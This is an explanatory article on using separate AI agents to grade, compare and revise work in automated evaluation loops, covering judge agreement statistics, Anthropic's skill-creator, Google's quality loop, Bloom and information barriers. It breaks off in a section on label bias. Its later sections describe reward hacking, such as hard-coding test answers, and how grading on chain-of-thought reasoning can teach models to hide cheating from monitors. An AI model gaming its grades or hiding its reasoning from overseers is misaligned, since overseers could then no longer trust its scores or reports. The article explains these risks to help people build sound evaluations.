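# Replacing human graders with isolated AI agents in automated evaluation loops

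## What human evaluators do, and why teams hand the work to models

Evaluating an AI system means giving it an input and judging the output by some standard. People traditionally did the judging when the output had no single right answer, as with chatbots and writing tools. Since 2023, teams have given more and more of this work to AI models. Some now use separate AI agents to run the whole evaluation loop, a repeated cycle in which the grades determine what happens next. These agents write the tests, grade the results and propose changes.

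Suppose a small company has a writing assistant that drafts workplace emails. Users complain that the drafts are too long, so the team rewrites the assistant's instructions to ask for shorter ones. The team then has to decide whether the new version is better than the old one.

An editor on the team picks forty requests from real use, including awkward ones such as a refused refund, a condolence note, and a reply to a thread with three conflicting dates. She then writes down that a good draft keeps every fact in the request, suits the recipient, and promises nothing the user didn't promise. She runs the old and new versions on every request, reads the eighty drafts, and marks each against her list. When two drafts for a request get the same marks, she compares them side by side and picks one. About halfway through, she notices a pattern in the new version's failures, which is that it tends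 to drop the deadline when it shortens a draft. From this she can tell why those drafts scored badly and what might fix them. At the end, she or her manager decides whether to release the new version to users.

Human evaluators do six jobs: choosing test cases, defining what counts as good, rating outputs, comparing versions, explaining failures and deciding whether to ship. When one person does all six, the jobs overlap. The editor may add "keeps the deadline" to her list only after reading a draft that lost it, and then she has to recheck the drafts she has already marked. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, describes much the same work. It recommends starting with 20 to 50 tasks from real failures and reading the records of individual runs, since a failed test can mean that the system made a mistake or that the grader rejected a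 valid answer.

### Models, agents and graders

A model here is a large language model, a program that has learned from a large body of text to produce text in reply to text. An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools. It can open a file, run a program or search the web, read the result and choose its next step. The context window is the text the model can see while it works, including its instructions and the results from its tools. An agent can also start a subagent, which is a separate run of a model for one task, with its own instructions and context window. Subagents share only what is passed between them, so a team can keep a judge from seeing, for example, the writer's explanation of why its draft is good.

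A rubric is a written list of criteria for scoring an output. Anthropic uses the word "grader" broadly, for code, a model or a person. The company recommends code wherever it will do, because it is fast, cheap and reproducible. Code can check that an email contains the date 14 March, but judging whether a condolence note is kind is hard for a program. In a loop of agents, the grader is the agent that scores an output against the criteria, and the worker is the agent or system that produced it.

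### From model judges to agents that inspect the work

Model judging became common after *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) compared a model's judgments with people's on a large scale. Existing automatic measures counted the overlap between an answer and a reference text, which is of little use for open questions, and human votes were slow and expensive to collect. The researchers wrote MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions in eight categories from writing to maths, and collected answers from six models. OpenAI's GPT-4 and 58 human labellers, mostly graduate students, judged the answers in pairs. The labellers cast about 3,000 votes.

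Agreement in this study meant the probability that two different judges, one drawn at random from each group, would give the same verdict on a random question. GPT-4 agreed with people 85% of the time, and people agreed with each other 81% of the time.

Those figures exclude ties. GPT-4 judged each pair twice, with the order swapped, and the researchers counted a tie if its verdict changed. With ties included, agreement fell to 66% between GPT-4 and people and 63% among people. Guessing would give 33% with three possible verdicts, compared with 50% with two. The 85% figure covers 859 of 1,343 votes, and the roughly one third left out presumably included many of the close calls. Zheng and colleagues also found that agreement rose from about 70% when the competing models were similar in strength to nearly 100% when they were very unequal. A team comparing two versions of the same assistant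 will probably see agreement closer to 70%.

The practice spread anyway, and Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2026), in *CyclicJudge*, call it the de facto standard for open-ended assessment.

A 2023-style model judge reads the text it is given and answers in one pass. That may be enough for an email, but it works less well for a software project, where someone has to check whether the files exist and what they contain. Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Agent-as-a-Judge*, built a judge that can make these checks. It maps the project, opens the file relevant to a requirement, and then rules on that requirement. They tested it on 55 programming tasks with 365 requirements, using the consensus of three human experts as the standard. On the work of OpenHands, an open-source coding agent, the agent judge matched the consensus on 90% of requirements, compared with 60% for a single-pass model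 judge.

Zhuge and colleagues then added the judge's abilities one at a time. Given only the question, the judge agreed with the experts on 65% of requirements. Agreement rose to 76% with a map of the project, 82% when the judge could also read files, and 90% when it could also locate the right file. Adding a memory of its earlier verdicts made the judge worse, because one wrong verdict led to others, so they left it out of the best version.

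*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) traces the shift from single-pass judges to ones that plan, use tools and check claims against the world. A second survey, *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026), similarly describes the newer judge as one that carries out checks and gathers outside evidence before it gives a verdict.

### What teams gain by the substitution

Cost is the most obvious reason teams hand grading to models. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, a study of how far models favour or disfavour their own outputs, had two models score 2,000 responses for $77.81 in fees. They estimated that human scoring would cost $5,000 to $7,500, assuming three people per response, two to three minutes each and $25 an hour. For specialised work, that estimate may well be low. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025), in *GDPval*,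 OpenAI's test of AI models on professional tasks, had experts compare pieces of work without knowing who or what had made them, and each comparison took over an hour on average. With nine comparisons per model on each of 220 tasks, that is roughly 2,000 hours of expert time per model, or fewer if an expert ranked several pieces in one sitting.

Speed matters because the underlying models keep changing, and the agent has to be evaluated again after each change. Descript, whose agent helps people edit video, used to grade that agent's work by hand. According to Anthropic, it switched to model graders, which use criteria from its product team and are periodically checked against human judgment. *Evals for subjective, stateful agents* (Zhu and Arasanipalai, 2026) reports that Descript can now get quality, cost and error figures for each model change in under six hours. Zhu and Arasanipalai work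 at Descript, so this is the company's own account.

Teams also use models because of the volume of grading. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of the medical answers that Google's search engine generates, used a model to grade 3,474 answers on 41,180 rubric criteria, with a separate request for each criterion. At a minute per criterion, one person would need nearly 690 hours. Anthropic's developer documentation recommends using many questions with slightly noisier automated grading rather than a few that people grade by hand.

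Consistency is a weaker argument for model judges than it first appears. Current judges mostly repeat their verdicts when the prompt is unchanged. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) reports median repeat rates of 96% and 99% for 2026 judges, depending on the set of questions. But small changes that should be irrelevant can still alter the verdict. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), one of the stronger judges changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the two answers swapped places. Judges that are each consistent can also disagree with one another, so a team that keeps one grader gets stable scores that partly reflect that grader's preferences. When Zhu and colleagues had five models score one another's MT-Bench answers, three different models came first, depending on which model did the scoring.

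### How often human experts disagree

Model graders are usually measured against human graders, whose own judgments vary. In *GDPval*, experts from the same occupation agreed with each other 71% of the time. An automated grader that OpenAI trained to imitate them agreed with them 66% of the time, but Patwardhan and colleagues still recommend using the experts.

Even when judging whether a piece of software did what the customer asked, pairs of experts in the study by Zhuge and colleagues disagreed on roughly 10% to 30% of requirements. Some disagreements came from ambiguous wording and others from plain error. The three experts then debated until they reached a consensus, and one expert's earlier judgments differed from it on nearly 24% of the requirements for one system. The first round took 58 hours, and reaching the consensus took another 28.5.

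Physicians don't do much better. For *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of a medical benchmark, two physicians per case judged whether an AI answer met each criterion on a list. Their balanced F1 with each other was 0.756, compared with 0.728 for physicians on overlapping cases from the English original. F1 runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of true cases a judge finds with the share of the judge's finds that are true. The balanced version averages the F1 for "met" and the F1 for "not met", so the rarer verdict counts as much as the common one.

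Experts also differ over what to look for. For *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), experts wrote their own rubrics independently. The rubrics had 10.7 criteria on average, and the mean difference between two experts' rubrics was 3.6. Only 46.7% of pairs of human scores fell within ten percentage points of each other, compared with 40% of pairs of one human and one automated score. The researchers count the closeness of these figures in the automated grader's favour. It is some evidence, but it isn't hard to come close to human agreement when that agreement is so low.

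In *MKA* (2026), a test of agents on professional tasks, human raters, by contrast, agreed 99.8% of the time when giving pass or fail verdicts on single criteria, and the automated rater agreed with them 96.2% of the time. The criteria probably left little to interpret. The pass/fail format can't fully explain the agreement, since the physicians also judged one criterion at a time. By Anthropic's standard, two experts judging a good task should independently reach the same verdict. Part of the editor's rubric can meet that standard, such as whether a draft includes a deadline. Whether a draft suits its recipient is more open to interpretation, so a grader that disagrees with the editor about that may not be wrong.

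### Percent agreement and Cohen's kappa

Most of the figures so far are percent agreement, the share of items on which two judges give the same verdict. It is easy to read and easy to misread, especially when most of the work is good. Suppose the editor and a grader each mark the same 100 drafts:

| | Grader passes | Grader fails |
|---|---|---|
| **Editor passes** | 85 | 5 |
| **Editor fails** | 5 | 5 |

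The two judges agree on 90 drafts out of 100. But each of them passes 90 drafts, and two judges who passed drafts at random at that rate would both pass a draft 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time and both fail it 0.1 × 0.1 = 1% of the time. They would therefore agree 82% of the time by chance.

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is the agreement beyond chance, as a share of the most that there could have been:

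kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. In *MKA* about 70% of verdicts were passes, so chance agreement was only 57.6%, and the automated rater's 96.2% agreement gives a kappa of 0.911. The agreement is six percentage points higher than in the editor's table, and the kappa is twice as large.

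The bottom row of the table matters most for shipping. The editor failed ten drafts, and the grader passed five of them. These false passes, bad outputs that the grader accepts, make up half of all the bad work, even though the grader and editor agree on 90% of drafts.

*Beyond Consensus* (Jain, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) reports a worse case in real data. Fourteen models judged feedback that other models had written on 366 faulty student programs, and their verdicts were compared with human labels. The judges typically accepted more than 96% of the valid feedback but caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Overall accuracy hid this because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. A judge that accepted exactly 96% of the valid feedback and caught exactly 25% of the invalid feedback would agree with the humans on about 91% of items, with a kappa of about 0.24. A judge that approved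 everything unread would agree on about 92.5%. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may catch more, but overall accuracy will make any lenient grader look better than it is when bad work is rare.

A high agreement rate can also make a harsh judge look better than it is. Zhuge and colleagues warn of this in the case of MetaGPT, a coding system that met only 22% of its requirements. The single-pass judge agreed with the experts on 84% of those requirements, but answering "not met" every time would have scored 78%.

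Kappa exposes such cases, but it doesn't tell a team which grader to use. Among the judges that Jain and colleagues tested, Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the largest share of invalid feedback, 53.5%, and accepted the smallest share of valid feedback, 83.8%. If 7.5% of the work is bad, those rates give an agreement of about 82% and a kappa of about 0.22. The lenient judge at the two thresholds scores higher on both measures, yet it passes three-quarters of the bad work, while Gemini passes less than half. If a false pass means an email goes out without its deadline, the editor would want the stricter grader. To identify it, she would have to count how many of the drafts she rejected each grader had passed.

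## Dividing the evaluator's work among separate agents

A grader takes over only one of the editor's six jobs, so something else has to do the other five before the loop can run without her. Anthropic's skill-creator, a published set of instructions for an agent, covers most of this work. It helps people write and test skills, which are folders of instructions that an agent reads before doing a particular kind of task.

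Anthropic's *Improving skill-creator* announced the March 2026 update that added tests, benchmarks and separate agents. The main instructions are in skills/skill-creator/SKILL.md in the GitHub repository anthropics/skills. Public Agent Wiki's *skill-creator skill (anthropics/skills)* reproduces them as they stood on 10 September 2026.

### One cycle of skill-creator

Suppose the email company has turned its assistant's instructions into a skill, and the editor wants to test a new version with an instruction to write shorter drafts. She talks only to the coordinating agent. It asks her what the skill should do and proposes two or three test prompts, worded as a real user would write them. Then it asks her whether they look right and whether she wants to add any.

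For each prompt, the coordinating agent starts two subagents at the same time. One reads the new skill, and the other reads a saved copy of the old one, or works without a skill if there is no earlier version. Each subagent gets the task, any input files and a folder for its output, but not the conversation in which the editor and the coordinating agent wrote the skill. Agent Skills' *Evaluating skills*, the documentation for the standard that skills follow, recommends this clean start so that the subagent relies only on the skill for guidance. NVIDIA uses the same paired design in its skill evaluator and reports the difference between the two scores as the skill's contribution.

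While the subagents work, the coordinating agent drafts assertions, which are statements that an output either satisfies or doesn't, such as "the draft includes the deadline". Anthropic tells the agent to explain them to the user, but doesn't tell it to wait for her approval. OpenAI's *Testing Agent Skills Systematically with Evals* advises defining success before writing the skill, while Agent Skills advises adding assertions after the first outputs, because people often don't know what a good output looks like until they have seen some. Anthropic's timing mostly prevents the agent from tailoring the first assertions to the outputs, but it also prevents the agent from learning from them, as the editor did from the draft that left out the deadline.

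Once a run finishes, a grader reads the assertions, the worker's output files and the transcript of what the worker did. *Grader Agent*, the grader's instruction file, requires it to fail an assertion unless the evidence shows that the assertion holds. For example, a file with the right name but the wrong contents fails. The grader must cite evidence for each verdict. It also checks claims that no assertion covers, such as a worker's statement that it filled in every field, and criticises any assertion that a clearly wrong output would pass.

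The separate grader is optional, though. Anthropic also lets the coordinating agent grade the runs, and that agent may have written both the skill and the assertions. *Evaluating agent skills* (2026), by BuidlGuidl, which makes tools for Ethereum developers, describes a test of four skills with a separate grader. Runs without a skill passed 40% of the assertions on average. To save time, the team then let each worker see the assertions and grade its own output, and every run passed every assertion, with or without a skill. After the team hid the assertions again and brought back the separate grader, runs without a skill passed 42%. Because the team had made both changes at once, the figures don't show how much of the inflation came from workers treating the assertions as a checklist and how much from lenient grading.

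Next, a script averages the pass rate, the time and the number of tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) for each version. An analyser looks for patterns that the averages hide. It flags assertions that give the same result for every version, and tests whose results vary widely between runs.

Assertions that always pass can make the difference between two versions look smaller. Suppose each of the editor's three prompts has three assertions: the draft keeps the deadline, stays under 150 words and greets the recipient by name. The new version passes eight of the nine checks (89%) and the old one passes six (67%). If both versions always greet the recipient by name, those three checks don't help distinguish them. Without them, the new version passes five of six (83%) and the old one three of six (50%). The gap grows from 22 percentage points to 33, although the drafts are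 the same.

The coordinating agent then opens a viewer in the editor's browser. One tab shows each prompt with its output and a comment box, with the formal grades collapsed. The other tab shows the benchmark. Anthropic's instructions stress, partly in capital letters, that the person should see the outputs before the agent starts revising. The editor writes and submits her comments.

Finally, the coordinating agent rewrites the skill, working mainly from the editor's comments and using the benchmark to catch glaring flaws. It also reads the transcripts, because a run can waste a lot of work and still produce a good output. Then it runs all the tests again. The cycle ends when the editor is happy, when she leaves all her comments blank, or when the changes stop making a meaningful difference.

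### Removing the person one step at a time

The editor confirms the prompts, reads the outputs, writes comments and decides when to stop. The plugin page for Anthropic's *Skill Creator* lists four specialised agents: an executor (the worker), a grader, a comparator and an analyser. It lists no designer, and the coordinating agent writes the tests in the same context in which it wrote the skill.

If the editor no longer confirms the prompts, the coordinating agent has to guess what users send. Its only information about the company may be one conversation and the text of the skill, so a kind of email that the skill doesn't cover will probably be missing from the tests too. With three prompts, one unrepresentative prompt is a third of the evidence, compared with a fortieth in the editor's own test.

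If nobody opens the viewer, only the grader reads the outputs. It can point out a bad outcome that no assertion covers, but it has to guess which outcomes matter to the company. Anthropic also tells the coordinating agent not to force assertions onto matters of taste, such as writing style, because a person will judge those. Without that person, a condolence note could pass every assertion about length and names and still have a tone that makes it unfit to send, and nothing would check for this unless the team added another judge.

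The editor's comments are harder to replace, because they determine which problems the next version addresses. Without them, the failed assertions determine this. An analyser could write substitute comments, but it would have to guess whether a failure had anything to do with the skill. *Skill evals for measurable agent self-improvement* (McKenzie, 2026) describes such a setup at the data software company Deephaven, where separate agents recommend changes after each run. Usually only one or two recommendations in a batch are worth acting on. When McKenzie let an agent apply the recommendations without review, the skill grew longer and the pass rate barely changed.

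In skill-creator, Anthropic also tells the agent to treat a blank comment as approval and to stop once all the comments are blank. A team that submitted the empty form just to keep the loop moving would therefore approve every draft without reading it.

Without the editor, the coordinating agent or a fixed threshold determines when to stop. Either can use the benchmark, but someone has to decide how to weigh gains in the pass rate against added time and tokens. Agent Skills gives the example of a skill that adds 13 seconds and raises the pass rate by 50 points, which is probably worthwhile, and one that doubles token use for two points, which might not be. For the email company, one lost deadline may matter more than ten overlong drafts, but every assertion counts the same in the pass rate, so the agent would have to guess which failures matter more.

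Skill-creator does include one loop that revises and retests without a person. It improves the short description that an agent reads to decide whether to open a skill. The coordinating agent writes 20 sample requests, some of which should make an agent open the skill and some of which shouldn't, and the user corrects the list. A script then tries the current description three times on each request, asks Claude for better wording, and repeats this for up to five rounds. It sets aside 40% of the requests and picks the description that does best on those, to avoid choosing one that only fits the other 60%. Grading is easier here than in the email loop because the agent either opened the skill or didn't, and a person has already decided which it should have done.

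Anthropic's instructions for Claude.ai, its chat service, instead keep the human reviewer and drop the separation between agents. Claude.ai has no subagents, so the agent that wrote the skill also does the test tasks, with everything it knows still in its context. Anthropic calls this less rigorous and expects human review to compensate. A fully automated loop would need the separation to compensate for the missing reviewer, but the guesses above are mostly about what the company wants, and a clean context doesn't provide that information.

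### The blind comparison and the analyser

Pass rates can't distinguish between two versions that both pass every assertion, so skill-creator offers an optional comparison of the two. Anthropic considers it unnecessary for most users because human review is usually enough. In a loop with no human review, the comparison would be the main check on aspects of quality that the assertions don't capture.

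The comparator receives two outputs labelled A and B, the original prompt and any assertions. The labels hide which version produced each output, to keep the comparator from favouring one version. According to its instruction file, *Blind Comparator Agent*, it reads both outputs before writing a rubric adapted to the task. The rubric has a content part (correctness, completeness, accuracy) and a structure part (organisation, formatting, usability). The comparator scores each criterion from 1 to 5, averages each part, averages the two parts and doubles the result for a score out of ten. The output with the higher score wins. Assertions are secondary evidence, and ties should be rare.

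Writing the rubric late lets the comparator include differences nobody foresaw, but the comparator may already have a favourite when it chooses the criteria. Since each comparison gets its own rubric, a score of 8 last week and 9 this week doesn't show that anything improved.

The equal weighting of content and structure could also matter a great deal for the editor. Suppose draft A keeps every fact but looks plain, and scores 5 for content and 3 for structure, for a total of 8. Draft B omits the deadline but is beautifully laid out, and scores 4, 3 and 4 on the content criteria and 5 for structure, for a total of about 8.7. Draft B wins, even if an assertion requires the deadline. A sensible comparator might avoid this by marking the missing deadline more harshly, and Anthropic does tell it to focus on correctness and completeness, but the formula doesn't enforce that.

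After the verdict, an analyser learns which version won. It reads the comparator's reasoning, both skills and both transcripts, scores how closely each worker followed its instructions, and suggests changes to the losing skill. The analyser's instructions, which Public Agent Wiki also reproduces, tell it to consider whether a weakness in the skill caused the worse output or was incidental, but don't tell it to check whether the output was actually worse. If the comparator picked the draft without the deadline, the analyser would explain why that draft was better and recommend changing the other version to match.

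The analyser that follows the comparison has a different job from the one that reads the benchmark, although Anthropic keeps the instructions for both in one file. The benchmark analyser must not suggest improvements, so a team that wants an agent to replace the editor's comments would need the other analyser or a new role like McKenzie's.

### Google's agent quality loop

*Driving the Agent Quality Flywheel from Your Coding Agent* (Melnyk and Dai, 2026) describes a Google evaluation loop that starts when a developer states a concern in plain language. A coding agent chooses metrics to test for it and has a model play the user in test conversations. Google's evaluation service grades the conversations, and the coding agent reads the results, proposes a fix and runs the evaluation again. The developer approves the plan and the fix, but doesn't have to write test cases or choose metrics.

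The main example is a travel-planning agent whose developer worried that it might ignore changes a customer made partway through a conversation. The coding agent proposed 25 simulated conversations, five for each kind of change, such as new dates or a different number of travellers. It also noticed that Google's built-in graders write a new rubric for each conversation, so a missed change would count as one criterion among several and the developer would have no consistent score to track. In one conversation, the travel-planning agent ignored a request for dorm rooms at a particular hostel and still scored 0.80 for task success, because it had met four of five criteria. The coding agent therefore added a metric that recorded only whether the travel-planning agent had acted on the change.

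On that metric, the agent ignored 21% of the changes. In three of the four failures, it had stored the right information but then repeated the old details to the customer. The rate fell to 5% after three sentences were added instructing the agent to check its reply against the latest request. The sample is small, so the result is less certain than the percentages suggest. Four failures are 21% of 19 conversations, so the metric apparently left out six of the 25, and 5% would be a single failure. The coding agent had also set its own threshold for acting at 20%. With one fewer failure, the rate would have been 16% and the loop would not have tried to fix the problem.

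Melnyk and Dai stress that whatever proposes a fix never grades it, because an optimiser that grades itself learns to game the metric. The grading is indeed separate, but in the travel example the coding agent proposed both the fix and the metric used to measure it. A separate grader can faithfully apply a badly chosen metric. The only safeguard is the developer who approves the plan, and a developer who can't name a metric may struggle to challenge the one proposed.

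The developer's worry also matters more than it seems to. In a second example, the coding agent was told only to find a real failure in an agent that handles software bugs. It found that in 14 of 15 cases the bug-handling agent had done the work correctly but hadn't listed the tools it used, which its instructions required. Adding one paragraph raised the share of responses with such a list from 0% to 96%. The lapse was real and easy to count, but the coding agent had to guess whether anyone using the bug-handling agent minded.

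### Bloom

Anthropic's *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) uses models for even more of the testing, but it only measures behaviour and does not make revisions. It estimates how often a model does something worrying, such as encouraging a user's delusions. A researcher describes the behaviour in a configuration file and can add example transcripts. One agent expands the description into an account of what to look for. Another invents scenarios, and a third runs them with the model under test, simulating both the user and any tools the model calls. A judge scores each transcript from 1 to 10 for the behaviour, and a second judge summarises the whole set. The main result is the share of transcripts that score 7 or more.

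For their benchmark, Gupta and colleagues tested 16 models on four behaviours, with three sets of 100 conversations for each combination, or 19,200 conversations in total. Devising, refining and generating the four evaluations took only a few days. The researcher is most involved before the large runs, when they generate a small sample and check that the scenarios capture what they meant. The large runs then proceed without them.

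To check the judge, the team scored 40 transcripts by hand. Claude Opus 4.1's scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.86 with the human scores, where 1 means that both ranked the transcripts in the same order. This probably overstates Opus 4.1's agreement with the human scores somewhat, because the team had refined the judge's instructions by studying mistakes made by that model and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

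However, the judge can only score behavior that the earlier agents bring out. Gupta and colleagues gave one model hidden instructions to become more and more cheerful as a conversation went on, and had different agents play the user. When GPT-5 played the user, the model's average score was only about one point above the normal model's, compared with about six points when the other agents did. The scenarios and the judge were the same each time. A team that used only GPT-5 as the simulated user might have concluded that the model was fine, and a better judge wouldn't have helped much.

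Human reading also explained a result that would have looked like a failure of the tool from the scores alone. Gupta and colleagues gave models ten different quirks in this way, and Bloom distinguished nine of the altered models from the normal one. The exception was the model with the self-promotion quirk. When the researchers read the transcripts, they found that the normal model promoted itself about as much as the altered one, so there was no difference to detect.

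### Who does what

The table follows skill-creator's division of labour and adds the simulated user from Google's loop and Bloom. It omits the decision to ship because none of these pipelines has an agent for that.

| Role | Input | Output | Human job replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer (in skill-creator, the coordinating agent) | The user's account of the task, and the skill | Test prompts and assertions | Choosing test cases and defining what counts as good |
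| Simulated user (Google, Bloom) | A scenario | The user's side of a conversation; in Bloom, also the tools' replies | Trying the system out |
| Worker | One test prompt, any files, and the new skill, the old skill or none | Output files and a transcript | None, since this is the system under test |
| Grader | Assertions, output files and transcript | A pass or fail for each assertion, with evidence, and criticism of the assertions | Rating outputs |
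| Comparator | Two outputs without their origins, the prompt, and any assertions | Its own rubric, scores and a winner | Comparing versions |
| Analyser, reading the benchmark | Grades, times and token counts for all runs, and the skill | Notes on patterns, with no suggested changes | Noticing patterns across outputs |
| Analyser, after a comparison | The verdict, both skills and both transcripts | Reasons for the result and suggested changes | Explaining failures and writing feedback |
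| Reviser (in skill-creator, the coordinating agent) | Comments, grades, transcripts and the current skill | A new version of the skill | Rewriting the instructions |

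## Deciding what each agent may see

When the editor graded a draft, she knew which version had produced it and probably which version she hoped would win. A team that splits her work among several agents can withhold both facts from the one that grades.

An information barrier is a rule or technical limit on what one agent in the loop can see or change. Teams use five main barriers: they give each test run its own context, keep the worker's reasoning from the grader, hide from the judge which version or model produced an output, withhold the criteria or test items from the worker, and stop the worker from editing the tests or the scores. Some of these are only instructions, such as telling an agent not to open a folder, which the agent can ignore more easily than it can get around a file permission.

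### A separate context for each test run

Suppose the editor and the coordinating agent are writing the skill, and the editor mentions that every refund email must copy in the finance team. The agent omits this from the skill. If the same agent then does the test tasks, it will probably copy in finance anyway, because the conversation is still in its context, and the test will pass. A real user's assistant will have only the skill, so it will leave finance out. Starting each run with a clean context prevents this false pass.

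Runs can also affect one another. An agent that writes forty emails in one context sees its earlier drafts, so a phrase from the third email may reappear in the next thirty-seven. Repeating a prompt three times in one context is a poor way to measure how much results vary, because the second and third attempts can copy the first.

Memory can undo this separation. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), an announcement about the company's service for running agents, introduced a process called dreaming, which reviews an agent's past sessions for patterns such as recurring mistakes and updates the memory that agents use in later sessions. This may help an agent at work, but in a test it could carry lessons from the old version's runs into the new version's, and the new version would get credit for any improvement they caused. A team could switch dreaming off during tests or give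 each version its own memory.

### Anthropic's Outcomes feature

A worker often argues in its reasoning that its output is right. For example, a worker that leaves the deadline out of a draft email may explain that the recipient already knows it. A grader that reads this explanation may accept the omission, but the recipient will never see the explanation. Without the reasoning, the grader is closer to the recipient's position.

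Anthropic built this barrier into Outcomes, a feature of the same service. The developer documentation, *Define outcomes*, describes how it works. The developer sends a description of the task, such as building a spreadsheet that values a company, and a required rubric. The worker starts immediately. Once it has produced something, the harness (the program that runs the agents) sets up a grader with its own context window. The grader scores the output on each criterion separately and explains what passed and what failed. If the output needs revision, the harness gives that explanation to the worker, which tries again.

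The loop stops when the output satisfies the rubric or the worker runs out of iterations. The default limit is three, and the developer can raise it to 20. The grader can also return "failed" if the rubric doesn't fit the task, for example because it contradicts the description. A person can interrupt or redirect the worker. The developer gets the grader's explanation but can't see the reasoning behind it, so a developer who suspects a false pass has little to check besides the explanation and the output.

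Anthropic says in the documentation that the separate window keeps the worker's implementation choices from influencing the grader. The grader still sees any choice that shows up in the output. If the worker assumes in the spreadsheet that revenue will grow by 30% a year, the grader can read that figure but not the worker's argument for it.

The documentation doesn't specify whether each round gets a new grader, which model does the grading, or what tools the grader has. A grader that kept its context between rounds would see its earlier complaints and might check only whether the worker had addressed them. A grader that ran on the worker's model could make the same mistakes as the worker. A grader without the right tools might not be able to check a spreadsheet's formulas.

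Anthropic claims that Outcomes raised task success by up to 10 points over an ordinary prompting loop, with the largest gains on the hardest problems. The 10-point figure is the best result rather than the typical one. Anthropic also reports improvements of 8.4% for Word documents and 10.1% for PowerPoint files. It measured all of these gains itself, the last two on internal benchmarks, and its announcement doesn't give the number of tasks, the starting scores or how it judged success.

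Even if the figures are accurate, they measure the effect of the whole feature. A worker with a written rubric and detailed feedback might improve a good deal even if it graded itself. To measure the effect of the grader's separate context window, Anthropic would have to keep the rubric, feedback and number of attempts the same and change only whether the grader could see the worker's context. The announcement doesn't report such a test.

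### What the grader gains and loses by reading the transcript

The skill-creator grader reads the worker's transcript as well as the output, and for some assertions it has to. If the skill requires the assistant to look up the customer's order before promising a refund, the grader can't tell from the finished email whether the assistant did so, because it may have guessed the right amount.

Reading an agent's reasoning is especially useful for catching reward hacking, which is getting a high score through a shortcut that defeats the purpose of the task. *CoT Monitoring*, an OpenAI paper from March 2025, describes using a second model to catch reward hacking in a coding agent by reading the agent's chain of thought, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. This could be far more effective than watching only the agent's actions and outputs. GPT-4o could effectively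 monitor the stronger o3-mini, so the monitor didn't need to be as capable as the agent.

The explanation may sway the grader. *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (Mahbub and Feng, 2025) offers some evidence of this. The researchers had five models answer multiple-choice questions about long passages, giving a short reason for each choice. Each model then judged pairs of answers, one right and one wrong, without being told who had written them. In one experiment, the researchers took cases where the judge had chosen the wrong option and swapped the reasons, so that the wrong option came with the other model's reason and the right option came with the judge's.

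The options were the same as before, but the verdicts changed. The three stronger judges chose the right option more often when it came with a reason they had written. The two weaker judges did worse, because the other model's reason made their original mistake more convincing. So an explanation can affect the verdict separately from the answer it supports. A worker's transcript is a long explanation, and if the grader runs on the same model, the transcript is also in the grader's own style.

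A team could keep some of the benefit by giving the grader a log of the worker's actions (the files it opened, the searches it ran and what came back) without its commentary. The log would show whether the worker had looked up the order, but not a shortcut that appears only in its reasoning, such as a decision to guess the amount and hope nobody checks. Another option is to grade the output first and then have a second agent read the full transcript for signs of cheating. This requires another run, but the worker's explanation can't affect the grade.

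### OpenAI's rule for graders in training

OpenAI also recommends hiding a model's reasoning from graders, mainly to keep the reasoning useful as evidence. The recommendation applies to reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a grader scores a model's attempts and high-scoring behaviour is made more likely. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, sets out initial guidelines that the company expects to change as it learns more. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one guideline is that automated graders should not be able to see the model's step-by-step reasoning, to prevent models from evading chain-of-thought monitoring.

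A coding model may write in its chain of thought that it can't solve a problem and will hard-code the answers the tests expect, and then do so. If a grader reads this and gives the attempt a low score, training will favour attempts that solve the problem honestly, but also attempts that hard-code the answers without mentioning it. After enough rounds, the model may cheat as often as before but no longer write about it, so anyone else who relies on the chain of thought to catch cheating will miss it too.

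OpenAI's *evaluating chain of thought monitorability* compares the chain of thought to a person's private thoughts, because training doesn't punish the model for what it writes there. In another post, OpenAI says it aims to avoid putting strong optimisation pressure directly on chains of thought, because monitoring depends on their staying informative and legible. But in *CoT Monitoring*, adding a monitor's verdict to the training reward produced more capable and better-aligned agents as long as the optimisation was mild. That makes the rule harder to keep, since a team that breaks it may see better results for a while.

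This rule keeps the reasoning only from the agent that sets the reward, so a person or another model can still read it. OpenAI uses chain-of-thought monitoring to detect reward hacking in its own models. The rule may not preserve the evidence indefinitely, though. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) concludes, from two measures that the researchers call imperfect, that models will become harder to monitor through their chains of thought as they become more intelligent.

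OpenAI's guidelines don't cover deployment, and a loop like skill-creator changes a set of instructions rather than the model, so the pressure on the reasoning is much weaker, though there may still be some. If a team keeps rewriting a skill until the grader has no objections to the transcripts, the instructions could end up producing cleaner transcripts but the same shortcuts. Sending suspicious transcripts to a person, without letting them affect the score, would avoid most of this problem.

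### Hiding which version or model produced the output

The comparator in skill-creator sees two outputs labelled A and B. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tests what happens when a label credits the work to the judge or to another model.

The experiment used no writing by the models, to rule out the possibility that a judge was responding to writing style. Each of ten models chose 20 story ingredients, such as an event or a character, from a fixed list of 200, and did this 30 times. The same ten models then scored all 300 selections from 1 to 7 for originality, coherence, how much the parts depended on one another, and whether the story would be worth telling. They saw no labels at this stage.

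The researchers then used these blind scores to match selections of similar quality. For each judge, they found 40 pairs of selections, one by the judge and one by another model, whose average scores were within 0.25 of each other. The judge scored every selection again, once labeled "your own selection" and once labeled "another language model", so half the labels were false.

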